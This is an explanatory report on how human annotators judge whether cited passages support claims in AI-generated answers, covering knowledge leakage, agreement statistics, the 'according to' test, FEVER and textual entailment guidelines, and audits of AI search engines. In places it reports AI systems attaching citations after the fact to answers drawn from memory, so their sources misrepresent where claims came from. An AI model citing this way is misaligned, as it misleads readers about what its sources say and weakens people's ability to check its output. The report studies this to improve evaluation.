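# Keeping human annotators to the cited evidence when they label claims

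## What annotators judge when a claim cites a passage

Many AI systems that answer questions also cite sources. A search assistant, for example, may put a number after each sentence that links to a web page. Many readers won't check the links, so researchers and developers hire annotators to do it systematically. An annotator reads a claim (usually one sentence of the answer, or part of one) and the passage cited for it, then follows written guidelines to label the claim as supported or not supported. The guidelines usually require annotators to judge from the cited passage alone and ignore anything else they know about the subject.

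Most cited answers come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches a collection of documents for the passages that look most relevant to a question. A language model then receives the question and those passages and writes an answer with citations. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up from TREC, a long-running series of search-system evaluations backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each system must answer in at most 400 words and link its sentences to the document segments meant to support them.

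Some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards, as *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out. Even a model that has the passages in its input may answer from what it learned in training and then attach whichever passage seems to fit. Wallat and colleagues found this pattern in up to 57% of citations in their experiment. Annotators who see only a claim and a passage cannot detect it, and nobody asks them to. But it affects the claims they label, because a model that has learned many facts and cites carelessly will produce many true sentences next to passages that don't support them.

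### Who the annotators are and where their labels go

Annotators' backgrounds vary widely between projects. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, recruited 34 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and admitted only those who had done well on five practice answers. NIST trains its own assessors for TREC. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, a test set of model-written summaries, used 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations (statements that a model adds without support). In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), nine medical residents and clinical fellows judged whether responses were accurate and complete, while other annotators judged whether retrieved passages supported particular statements. This division of labour makes sense because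 judging medical accuracy requires a doctor's knowledge, which annotators should not rely on when judging support.

One use of the labels is to score systems. Liu and colleagues tested four commercial search engines in early 2023 and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they belonged to. TREC also gives half credit for partial support, where the passage backs only part of a sentence. Upadhyay and colleagues give an example of a three-sentence answer in which the first sentence has a partly supporting citation, the second has a fully supporting one, and the third has none. The credit comes to 1.5, which gives a score of 0.75 when divided by the two citations and 0.5 when divided by the three sentences. If an annotator happens to know that the unsupported part of the first sentence is true and marks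 the citation as full support, the scores rise to 1.0 and 0.67, even though the answer and its citations are the same.

Developers also use human labels to test automatic checkers. Human labelling is slow (Liu and colleagues' crowdworkers needed about four minutes per cited answer), so many evaluations now rely on a model judge, a language model that labels claims in place of an annotator. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a model judge matched researchers' labels 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge had passed a claim that the researchers had not. If the researchers had filled gaps in the evidence from their own knowledge, some of those disagreements would have disappeared, and a lenient judge would have seemed more accurate than it was.

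Human judgments are also used to train models. Liu and colleagues mention that Nakano and colleagues (2021) and Menick and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning from human preferences to train models to answer questions with supporting evidence. In this method, people compare or rate outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. Preferences are less specific than support labels but have the same weakness. If raters reward true answers with poor evidence, the model will learn to produce more such answers.

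### Truth and support come apart

A claim has citation support if the cited passage by itself backs the whole claim. Researchers usually define this by asking whether one could say "according to this passage" followed by the claim. Support is separate from factual correctness, which is whether the claim is true regardless of what the passage says. Liu and colleagues call the two "verifiability" and "factuality".

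Suppose someone asks a system when the Eiffel Tower was finished. The correct answer is 1889. The table pairs a true answer and a false one with invented passages that either support them or don't.

| | The passage backs the claim | The passage does not back the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim:** "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1889." | "Workers finished the Eiffel Tower in March 1889." | "Gustave Eiffel's company built the Eiffel Tower for a world's fair in Paris." |
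| **False claim:** "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1899." | "Workers finished the Eiffel Tower in March 1899." (The page has a misprint.) | "Gustave Eiffel's company built the Eiffel Tower for a world's fair in Paris." |

Outside knowledge does little harm when the claim is true and the passage supports it. An annotator who knows the date and one who has never heard of the tower should both choose "supported". Outside knowledge also does little harm when the false claim is paired with the sentence about the world's fair. That sentence gives no date, so annotators should reject the claim whether or not they know the real date.

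The true but unsupported claim is harder to label. The passage about the fair doesn't give a year, so the correct label is "not supported". But many people know that Paris held a world's fair in 1889, and an annotator who knows this may fill in the year without noticing, believe the passage gave it, and label the claim "supported". This report uses the term "knowledge leakage" for any change in a support label caused by what the annotator knew beforehand.

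*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example in which a news article mentions that Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and a model's summary turns this into a statement about winning the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would read the two as equivalent because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but for anyone else the article doesn't establish the claim. The paper has a separate category for claims that follow only from the document plus some outside fact, and about 9% of the model-written sentences in its collection fell into it. In a starker example from Wallat and colleagues, a system states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, which almost any annotator would already know, and cites a document that only praises Berlin's nightlife.

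When a claim is false but supported, an annotator's knowledge pushes the label down instead of up. Suppose the cited page wrongly gives the date as 1899 and the system repeats it. The citation is correct, and the error is in the source. Wallat and colleagues note that a wrong answer can have a correct citation for this reason. But an annotator who knows the true date has to put "supported" next to a statement they know is false. That feels like endorsing it, so they are tempted to write "not supported".

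Both errors can come from a single passage. Bao and colleagues imagine a source stating that "water has a smell". Judged against that source, the true claim that water is odourless is a hallucination, while the false claim that water smells would be supported. An annotator who labelled from general knowledge would get both wrong.

Because the two errors shift the support rate in opposite directions, they can cancel out. If leakage led annotators to mark ten unsupported claims out of a hundred as supported, and ten supported claims as unsupported, the overall support rate would stay the same, but a fifth of the labels would be wrong. An even balance seems unlikely, though. Most pages get plain facts right, so false claims with faithful citations are probably much rarer than true claims with weak ones. If so, leakage will make systems look better than they are overall. Ding and colleagues'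 9% gives some idea of how common upward errors could be, at least in summaries. The downward errors are harder to estimate.

All of this assumes that the annotator's beliefs are correct, which is usually but not always the case. Leakage moves labels towards those beliefs, so an annotator who firmly misremembers the date as 1899 may reject the true claim even though its passage supports it, and accept the false claim even though its passage doesn't.

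Some guidelines explicitly limit annotators to the text they are given. In *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026), research assistants were told to use only the displayed passage and to ignore whether a claim might be true on other grounds. Annotators following the protocol in *ragR* (2026), which presents a software package for building and assessing RAG systems, are to judge support "by the supplied context only, not general truth".

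Other evaluations collect both judgments separately. In a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union and led by the BBC, professional journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants, with accuracy and sourcing as separate criteria (EBU, 2025). AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that they found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the responses and major accuracy problems in 20%. Sourcing covers more than citation support, since it includes missing attributions, but a single quality grade would still have hidden the difference between the two figures.

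### Consistent labels and correct labels

A good set of support labels is both reliable and valid. Labels are reliable to the extent that repeated or independent labelling gives the same result, and valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with two thermometers, a mercury one whose repeated readings vary by 0.1°C and an infrared one whose readings vary by 0.4°C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, but if its scale were printed two degrees too high, its readings would still be consistent but wrong.

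Researchers usually estimate reliability by having two or more annotators label the same items independently. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which they chose the same label. This measure also counts agreement that occurs by chance. Two people who flipped coins to choose between "supported" and "not supported" would agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that the annotators achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

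κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example with 100 items and two categories, and its numbers can easily be applied to citation labels. If two annotators both choose "supported" for 50 claims, both choose "not supported" for 20, and disagree on the other 30, their observed agreement is 0.70.

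The expected agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. The first chose "supported" for 70 claims and the second for 60. If they had assigned labels at those rates without looking at the claims, both would have chosen "supported" with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and "not supported" with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The expected agreement is the sum, 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, so 70% agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance.

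Percent agreement can be much higher than kappa. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which traces the numbers in AI-written research papers back to the underlying files, an annotator relabelled 20 claims without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the originals in 75% of cases, and kappa was 0.56. In *ragR*, two annotators agreed on 95.4% of the statements drawn from answers about an anatomy textbook, but kappa was only 0.604 because nearly every statement was supported, which made chance agreement very high.

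Krippendorff's alpha is similar but also handles any number of annotators and missing labels, and can count some disagreements as worse than others. Bao and colleagues used it for *FaithBench* and got 0.679 when they sorted summaries into two classes, and 0.58 when they added a third for questionable cases. Their annotators worked alone in the first round, where alpha could be as low as 0, and then discussed their labels in a second round, which raised it considerably. Some of that increase surely came from annotators catching each other's oversights. But labels settled by discussion are no longer independent, and a persuasive annotator who knows the subject can sway others with outside knowledge as easily as with a careful reading of the passage.

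Artstein and Poesio argue that reliability is necessary for validity, since annotators who contradict each other cannot all be right. It doesn't guarantee validity, because two observers may share the same prejudice. For citation labels, that prejudice can be shared knowledge. Two golf fans will agree perfectly because both accept the green jacket as proof of a Masters win. If one of them is replaced by somebody who has never watched golf, agreement falls, even though the new annotator's label is correct.

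In one *ragR* experiment, which used *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* as its source, the two annotators agreed on 96.1% of the statements they checked for support in the retrieved text. Their instructions ruled out outside knowledge. They may well have followed them, but the agreement rate doesn't show that they did, because two people who had read the book and answered from memory could have agreed just as often.

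## The "according to" test and the knowledge it allows

Annotators can check a claim by putting "according to this passage" in front of it, but the test has to allow some of the knowledge that readers bring to every sentence. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023) formally defined the test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* and tried it out with trained annotators. They call a claim that passes "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS), and they leave the quality of the source to other evaluations.

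### Working out what a claim means

Before annotators can compare a claim with a passage, they have to understand the claim. This is easiest when the claim is a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can understand knowing only when it was written. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" is a standalone proposition. "He was 25 years old" isn't, because the reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" isn't either, because he was 25 for only one year and the reader can't tell what time the sentence refers to. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies, but the annotator needs to know when it was written, because it was false in 2010 and true in 2021.

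Most sentences in real answers depend on what came before. In one example, a user asks for the name of Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "25 years old". The annotator has to expand this reply into a full sentence about Harrison and the album, then check that sentence against the passage. Linguists call the expanded version an explicature. It has the same truth conditions as the original words but makes sense without the earlier conversation.

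Some replies have no explicature. If the system had answered the question about Harrison's age with "the band was The Beatles", nobody could say which band "the band" referred to, and the claim would fail before anyone looked at the source. The definition also excludes questions such as "Have you heard that album?", because even a clear question can't be true or false.

### The generic hearer

If a claim gets this far, the annotator applies the test. The system must have supplied one or more passages, and "a generic hearer will, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm" the statement "According to P, s", where P stands for the passages and s for the claim.

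Suppose a Wikipedia paragraph gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968, but never mentions his age. Rashkin and colleagues still count the claim that he was 25 when the album came out as supported, because the hearer can work out his age from the dates. Annotators who are barred from using outside knowledge can therefore still accept claims that don't repeat the passage's wording.

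Besides arithmetic, the hearer has to work out that "his album" means Harrison's album. Rashkin and colleagues attribute this step to common sense and cultural knowledge, namely that George is usually a man's name in English and that musicians release albums. It would be unreasonable to reject the claim just because the passage explains neither.

The definition leaves open how much a generic hearer knows. Rashkin and colleagues describe the hearer as a "theoretical idealization" and replace it in practice with a pool of annotators, who may differ in background knowledge and in how strictly they apply the test. Each project also has to set the "chosen level of confidence" for itself. More claims will pass if annotators may accept a claim that the passage makes probable than if they must be almost certain.

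The annotators worked from plainer instructions, which told them to ask whether they could accurately say "according to the document" followed by the system's response. They had to check every part of the response and answer no if any part was missing from the document or misrepresented it. They were also given advice from the ethics handbook of NPR, the American public radio network, to imagine that they had written the source and consider whether they would accept the response as an accurate account of it.

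This advice can lead to conflicting readings when background knowledge matters. Checking every part of a claim favours a literal reading, while imagining what the author would say favours a more generous one, because authors know their subject. For example, the journalist who wrote that Jack Nicklaus put on a green jacket in 1963 would surely agree that he had won the Masters, although the article never said so.

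### Hiding the source

Annotators labelled each item in two stages. They first saw the system's output and any earlier conversation, with the source hidden, and said whether they could understand all the information in the output. If they could, they then saw the source and said whether it fully supported the output.

The source is hidden because people try to fill in what a vague sentence leaves out, and having the source on the screen makes this easy. If a summary says only that "the defender" is leaving his club, and the article beside it names him, an annotator may fill in the name and so judge a clearer summary than the one the system wrote. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source was crucial for getting strict judgments of clarity.

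The first stage's effect on the support labels is less certain. In a follow-up experiment, untrained annotators labelled 200 summaries, some of them using a version of the task without the first stage. Experts had already labelled 50 of these summaries, and annotators agreed with them about equally often in both versions. Annotators also took about the same time (210 seconds per item without the first stage and 204 with it), and both versions produced the same ranking of the summarisation models. Annotators who skipped the first stage rated their understanding of the instructions lower, at 3.9 out of 5 instead of 4.5, but only five to ten people used each version. Fifty summaries are too few to rule out a modest effect on the labels.

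Hiding the source can't stop annotators from using their memory. In the first stage, memory is almost all they have for working out who or what a sentence is about. One summary in the study began "Charlie Stayt was broadcasting live from a primary school in Southampton". A British viewer would recognise Stayt as a television presenter, while someone elsewhere might wonder who he was and why he was broadcasting. The annotators marked this summary as understandable, but the experts disagreed.

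### How well the annotators agreed

The main study used nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, all native speakers of Indian English and none with a background in linguistics. They began with a pilot of 50 to 100 items and wrote a justification for every label. Rashkin and colleagues used the justifications to find common mistakes and revise the instructions. They later added rulings on difficult cases that the annotators had collected. Annotators could also flag an item and skip it, for example if the source was garbled or understanding it required expert knowledge.

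Five annotators then labelled each item, and the majority label became the final one. The items came from four datasets: two of answers in conversations (QReCC and Wizard of Wikipedia), one of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and one of sentences describing tables (ToTTo). The table gives the percentage of label pairs that agreed, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets. The last column compares individual annotators with the experts, who labelled only two of the datasets.

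| Dataset | Is it understandable? | Does the source support it? | Support, compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | 96% (0.91) | 89% (0.76) | 78% (0.54) |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 93% (0.60) | 88% (0.79) | – |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 80% (0.46) | 89% (0.69) | 86% (0.61) |
| ToTTo | 95% (0.84) | 92% (0.74) | – |

Agreement on support was fairly high and varied little between datasets. Agreement on clarity varied much more and was lowest for the news summaries, where the annotators' agreement with the experts was slightly worse than chance (an alpha of −0.04).

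The experts were two of the paper's authors. They labelled 50 items from each of the two datasets, first separately and then together, and could mark an item as acceptable either way. The annotators agreed with one another more than with the experts. Most of the disagreements involved vague wording in the source or the output, which the annotators tended to treat leniently and the experts critically. For the conversational answers, most disagreements about support involved names.

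Rashkin and colleagues also checked that the labels depended on the evidence. They trained some models to answer QReCC questions with the document and others to answer without it. Annotators judged 87% to 88% of the understandable answers to be supported when the model had the document, compared with 22% to 25% when it did not. This is reassuring, but it is a weak test of knowledge leakage. The models were small, and their answers from memory were probably often wrong, so annotators who judged by truth alone would have rejected many of them too. A model that usually answers correctly from memory would make a harder test.

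### Films, surnames and a musical

Rashkin and colleagues made up an example to show how difficult these judgments can be. A passage gives the running times of three films as 178 minutes for the theatrical edition of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, 179 for *The Two Towers* and 201 for *The Return of the King*. The claim is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the passage doesn't identify these three films as the trilogy, and it mentions the theatrical edition only for the first. Rashkin and colleagues point out that people differ in whether they know such things, and they don't say whether the passage supports the claim.

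The "according to" wording doesn't settle whether the passage supports the claim. A journalist with those three figures might write "according to the distributor, the trilogy lasts 558 minutes", and the distributor wouldn't object. But a reader who had never heard of the films couldn't infer the claim from the passage.

Replacing the real names with invented ones makes the gap easier to see. If a passage gave the running times of three films called *Ash*, *Birch* and *Cedar*, nobody could work out the length of "the Harrow trilogy" from it. The claim about Harrison would still follow with an invented name, because any musician born in February 1943 who released a first solo album in November 1968 was 25 when it came out. So if annotators must judge from the cited passage alone, they should mark the trilogy claim as unsupported. An evaluator who assumes the generic hearer is a regular filmgoer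 could still defend marking it as supported.

The cases that divided annotators and experts in the real data look more trivial. In one, the system states that John Mayer created a charity called the Back to You Fund in 2002, and the supporting sentence calls him only "mayer". In another, the claim is about John Adams, and the relevant sentence says that "adams" began reading law in 1756. The annotators accepted both claims, and the experts rejected them. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that some people may have used background knowledge to decide that these were the right Mayer and the right Adams.

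The annotators may have used outside knowledge, but they didn't need it. Both passages contain the full name elsewhere. In the first, the charity auctions "exclusive john mayer items", and the second has a caption for a portrait of John Adams. Someone who had never heard of either man could have made the connection by reading on. The labels alone can't show whether the annotators did this or relied on memory, and it isn't obvious that the experts' stricter labels were better.

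Annotators were sometimes stricter about names. They judged one claim about Ann Veneman, a former US agriculture secretary, unsupported by a document that never gave her full name, and Rashkin and colleagues report that annotators were often sensitive to such gaps. Fame might explain part of the difference, since John Mayer and John Adams are better known than Veneman, especially outside the United States. If so, the label for the same kind of gap would depend on how famous the person is.

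Annotators also rejected true details that the source left out. One human-written answer says that "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The cited passage is about Liverpool Football Club, whose fans sing the song, and it names the musical but not the year. The annotators marked the answer as unsupported. They may have set aside what they knew, or perhaps none of them knew when *Carousel* opened.

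These examples suggest roughly where permitted knowledge ends. Annotators have to use their reading competence to understand words, follow pronouns, connect "mayer" with "john mayer" on the same page and do simple sums. They also need common sense, meaning general facts that practically every adult knows, such as that musicians release albums. The outside knowledge they should leave out is mostly about particular people, works and events, such as which films belong to a trilogy or when a musical opened.

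But some general facts are also specialised. Changing Nicklaus's name wouldn't remove the problem with the green jacket, because the missing fact is about a golf custom. A project has to decide how widely known such a fact must be before annotators may use it.

### FEVER's dictionary

Putting the extra facts on the screen is one way to avoid guessing what everybody knows. The *Annotation Guidelines* for FEVER, a large dataset of claims checked against Wikipedia, take this approach. Annotators first wrote claims based on Wikipedia sentences and altered some of these claims to make new true and false ones. They then looked for sentences that supported or refuted each claim. For this step, they had to use common-sense reasoning but not their own world knowledge.

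The organisers supplied a "dictionary" of extracts from other Wikipedia pages, mainly those that the original sentence linked to. This was a compromise, because claims based on a single sentence would be too easy, but annotators who could draw on anything they knew would write claims that nobody could back with evidence from the dataset. In one example, the original sentence lists India's neighbours, and the dictionary entry for China says that it has the world's largest population, which was true when the guidelines were written. An annotator could therefore write that India shares a border with the world's most populous country.

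The dictionary mattered even more when annotators checked claims. They had to ask whether the selected sentences alone gave them stronger reason to believe or disbelieve the claim and, if they weren't certain, what information they would have to add. They then ticked the smallest set of dictionary sentences that supplied the missing information. If the dictionary didn't contain it, they could search for another Wikipedia page and add it.

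One claim in the guidelines is that the actor Colin Firth is a Gemini. His page gives his date of birth as 10 September 1960. Many people could reject the claim from memory, but the annotator has to add the page about Gemini, which says that the sign runs from 21 May to 21 June. To check whether John McCain is a conservative, the annotator combines a sentence about his nomination by the Republican Party with another about the party's ideology. (The guidelines list this pair as refuting the claim, which must be a slip.)

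This turns background knowledge into evidence that somebody else can inspect. Annotators who judge citations can't fully copy the method, because they are grading the system's choice of passage. FEVER's annotators were trying to reach a verdict on the claim, so it made sense for them to fetch a missing fact. If the passage about running times doesn't identify the films in the trilogy, adding a sentence that does would repair the citation before grading it. But annotators can still ask what they would have to add. If it is a fact about a particular film, person or event, the citation doesn't fully support the claim.

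FEVER's organisers couldn't put every fact in the dictionary, so they also relied on common sense. Annotators could assume that a person has only one place of birth. If a sentence dated the last episode of *Friends* to 2004, they could use it to refute the claim that David Schwimmer stopped acting in the show in 2005.

The annotators and organisers agreed on further rules as the work went on. Somebody who has won five Academy Awards has also won three, and anyone who has won one was nominated. A person can have several citizenships. A page may not list all of someone's jobs, so a page that calls a person an actor doesn't refute the claim that they are a lawyer. Annotators could flag claims with vague words such as "many" or "famous". These rules cover knowledge that most people would never think to write down, but the annotators evidently needed them to label consistently.

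In one example, FEVER's guidelines wrongly count the claim "Water occurs artificially" as refuted by a sentence saying that water "also occurs in nature". Water could occur in both ways, and the word "also" if anything suggests that it does. An annotator who knows that water is a natural substance might not notice the mistake, so common sense can hide a weak inference as well as fill a harmless gap.

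### What a typical reader would infer

Other researchers have deliberately let annotators use more knowledge. In 2004 some of them began organising Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE), a series of contests in which systems had to decide whether one short text followed from another. For example, a text that describes Yoko Ono unveiling a statue of her late husband, John Lennon, entails that she is Lennon's widow. The organisers hoped that such a general test would be useful for search, question answering and summarisation.

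*A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reproduces the annotation guidelines from the textual entailment contests. Under these guidelines, a text t entails a hypothesis h if "typically, a human reading t would infer that h is most likely ...". Annotators could answer yes when an inference was very probable but not certain, and they could assume common knowledge. The guidelines for the second contest, held in 2006, give examples of such knowledge: a company has a CEO, a CEO is an employee, and an employee is a person.

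In one pair that the organisers labelled yes, someone in the text recalls a visit to "Shapiro's office in Century City", and the hypothesis is that Shapiro works in Century City. He probably does, though people sometimes keep an office in one place and do most of their work elsewhere.

Stanford researchers also invited crowdworkers to use their knowledge of the world when they built SNLI, a much larger dataset presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

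These instructions suit their purpose of testing whether a system understands text roughly as people do, but they would cause trouble in a citation task. Under the RTE definition, an annotator could pass the claim about Nicklaus and the Masters. The "according to" test concerns what the source says, which is narrower than what a reader may conclude from it. But the two standards are worded similarly, and the generic hearer closely resembles the typical human reader of RTE, so annotators could easily slip from one standard to the other.

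### Can permitted knowledge be delimited?

RTE's loose definition soon led to an argument. Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, argued that the inferences people draw from a text come in three well-defined kinds and one vaguer kind. The well-defined ones are:

- Entailments in the strict sense, where the conclusion is true in every situation in which the text is true.
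- Presuppositions and similar inferences that come with particular words. "Anna stopped smoking" takes it for granted that she used to smoke.
- Conversational implicatures, which depend on the assumption that speakers are being helpful. "Some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed.

The vaguer kind rests on generally available world knowledge. Zaenen and her colleagues argued that some examples from the first RTE contest fitted none of the four. They wanted more test items that clearly illustrated a recognised pattern of inference.

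Christopher Manning, a computer scientist and linguist at Stanford, took the other side. In the subtitle of a 2006 manuscript, Manning wrote that textual inference is "hard to circumscribe, but you know it when you see it", and that language technology needs it. In a talk the same year, *Robust Textual Inference*, Manning described the task as drawing the conclusions a human would draw from a text, using whatever common sense that takes. If a text says that Romano Prodi met George Bush to discuss abolishing farm subsidies in Europe and the US, a system should conclude that the two men met and that the US has farm subsidies. It should not conclude that Bush abolished subsidies in Europe. People get this right without sorting inferences into kinds.

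Another of Manning's examples shows how a strict limit could exclude useful facts. A text says that Jorma Ollila joined Nokia in 1985 and held several management positions before "taking the helm" in 1992. A system that extracts facts about companies should record that he was Nokia's CEO. It is hard to say whether that inference depends on knowing an English idiom or knowing how companies work, but anyone using the system would want the fact either way.

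Both sides criticized the word "entailment", according to *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*. The word has a stricter meaning in linguistics than it had in the contests.

The results of the second RTE contest give some support to Manning's view. Annotators agreed on 89.2% of the test pairs on average, with a kappa of 0.78, although the guidelines left a great deal to their judgment. But the organisers then removed 18.2% of the pairs because annotators had disagreed about them, and another 25.5% because they seemed controversial, too difficult or redundant. People may know an inference when they see it in clear cases, but the final set excluded over two-fifths of the pairs. Researchers who evaluate citations can't discard difficult claims without misrepresenting how well the system performs.

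More annotators wouldn't necessarily resolve the difficult cases. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found that disagreements about what follows from a text often persisted with more ratings and different amounts of context. These disagreements aren't just carelessness, since some readers apparently have different standards for making that judgment. A majority vote hides those differences.

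With Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch's approach, two annotators who disagree can look for the step on which they differ. But their categories don't provide a full answer either, because the vague fourth category contains the cases that cause trouble for citation labels. An annotator in Hyderabad also can't tell from the phrase "generally available" whether such knowledge includes the plot of an American musical.

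Later guidelines draw the line differently. *BenchIE^FL* (2024), a benchmark for systems that extract facts from sentences, allows "light" inference, where the fact is simply true whenever the sentence is, and excludes "heavy" inference, which takes reflection, a combination of logical steps or external knowledge. Its examples of heavy inference include upper and lower limits, so an annotator presumably couldn't infer at least three Academy Awards from five, which FEVER's annotators expressly allowed. Calculating Harrison's age would probably be excluded too. These rules would produce different support rates for the same answers, though none is wrong for its own task.

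As a compromise, *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) proposes keeping the reasoning strict, stating any missing knowledge as an assumption, and judging separately how likely that assumption is. The conclusion in the Shapiro example then depends on the stated assumption that people work where they have their offices. The reader can accept both the assumption and the conclusion, but can no longer mistake the assumption for part of the text.

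The same work shows why probability isn't enough. If Peter has three children, there is about an 85% chance that they aren't all daughters, yet it would be odd to say that one can infer this from the statement that he has three children. Similarly, a cited passage that describes someone as a professional basketball player makes it very likely that he is over six feet tall, but it doesn't support that claim because it doesn't report his height.

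For citation labels, Zaenen and her colleagues have the stronger argument, even if Manning is right that no natural boundary separates knowledge of language from knowledge of the world. Manning wanted systems to draw the conclusions that people find useful, but an annotator who checks a citation has to decide whether the cited passage itself supports the claim. That requires separating what the passage says from what the reader adds. The boundary will be partly arbitrary, but a project can choose one, illustrate it with examples and add rulings as new cases come up, as FEVER's annotators did when they had to decide whether five Oscars include three.

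## Why protocols forbid outside knowledge

Forbidding outside knowledge has drawbacks. A pharmacist may have to mark a dangerous claim as supported because the cited page contains the same mistake, and all annotators have to reject some sentences they know to be true. Researchers accept these drawbacks because of who reads citations, who labels them, how much sources vary in quality, and how language models come to cite them.

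### Readers who don't already know

Readers who don't already know when the Eiffel Tower was finished need a citation for the date, and they have only the claim and the cited page to go on. If a support label is meant to show whether these readers could check the claim, annotators have to work with the same material, without adding facts from memory.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about the latest discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope. The answer states that Webb took the first direct image of an exoplanet (a planet orbiting another star). The cited NASA page reports only that researchers used Webb to confirm an exoplanet for the first time. Somebody who had to ask the question would probably miss the difference, though an astronomer would see it at once.

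Liu and colleagues hold that every statement about the outside world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a generated statement may be wrong and what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. Their guidelines for annotators also require a source for "The sky is blue" and for a claim that the basketball player LeBron James took 261,960 breaths in February 2023. "The moon landing was staged" needs a source too, but "I believe that the moon landing was staged" doesn't, because it only reports the speaker's belief.

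Obvious facts may not need a citation, but annotators still have to decide whether any citation the system provides supports its claim. A project could exempt the colour of the sky from needing a source, but if the system cited a page about sea fishing for it, the citation would still be bad. Liu and colleagues' software kept the two decisions separate by letting annotators untick sentences that needed no source, but not sentences that already had a citation. An exemption also requires somebody to decide what is obvious, which can vary by country, as with the Pope's religion.

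Users also care whether an answer is true, probably more than they care about its links. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is important because people may not bother to check sources. But truth is hard to judge for all but the simplest claims, so they measured only whether readers could check the answers.

This objection is a reason to add a separate truth label rather than loosen the support label, because a looser support label would hide changes that matter. Oumi, an AI start-up, tested Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. It used one model to judge whether each summary was correct and another to judge whether the linked pages backed each sentence. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% when Google moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3, but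 the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. So the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Google says the study has "serious holes". If the figures are roughly right, though, a truth label alone would have shown only the improvement in accuracy.

### Support in 2023 and in 2026

The 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues was an early large test of commercial systems by this standard. Between late February and late March, they put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The questions included old Google searches, posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, how-to topics, debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Annotators rated how fluent and useful each answer seemed, removed sentences that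 needed no source, and compared the rest with the cited pages.

Overall, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported and 74.5% of citations were accurate, but the engines differed widely. Only 11.1% of YouChat's sentences were fully supported, which greatly lowered the overall average. The other three engines ranged from 58.7% to 68.7% and averaged 65%. Citation accuracy ranged from 63.6% for YouChat to 89.5% for Bing Chat.

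The annotators nonetheless liked the answers, rating their usefulness 4.5 out of 5. YouChat got the highest usefulness rating and Bing Chat the lowest, the reverse of their order for accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that engines which copied closely from their sources cited them accurately but often missed the point of the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, for example, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Four engines are too few to establish a general pattern, but the ratings show that annotators can find an answer useful even if it lacks good citations.

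Recent audits have concentrated on Google's AI Overviews, and their results differ widely. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to split these into short claims and compare 98,020 of them with the cited pages. In this check, 11.0% of the claims lacked proper support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted on 1.4%.

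In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result from 3,611 health questions they submitted in September 2026. An automatic classifier labelled only 47.1% of the cited statements as supported. It was stricter than the human coders who checked 100 of its labels, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Another 20.8% of all statements were uncited factual claims. If these also count as unsupported, as they did in 2023, the share of supported statements falls to about 40%.

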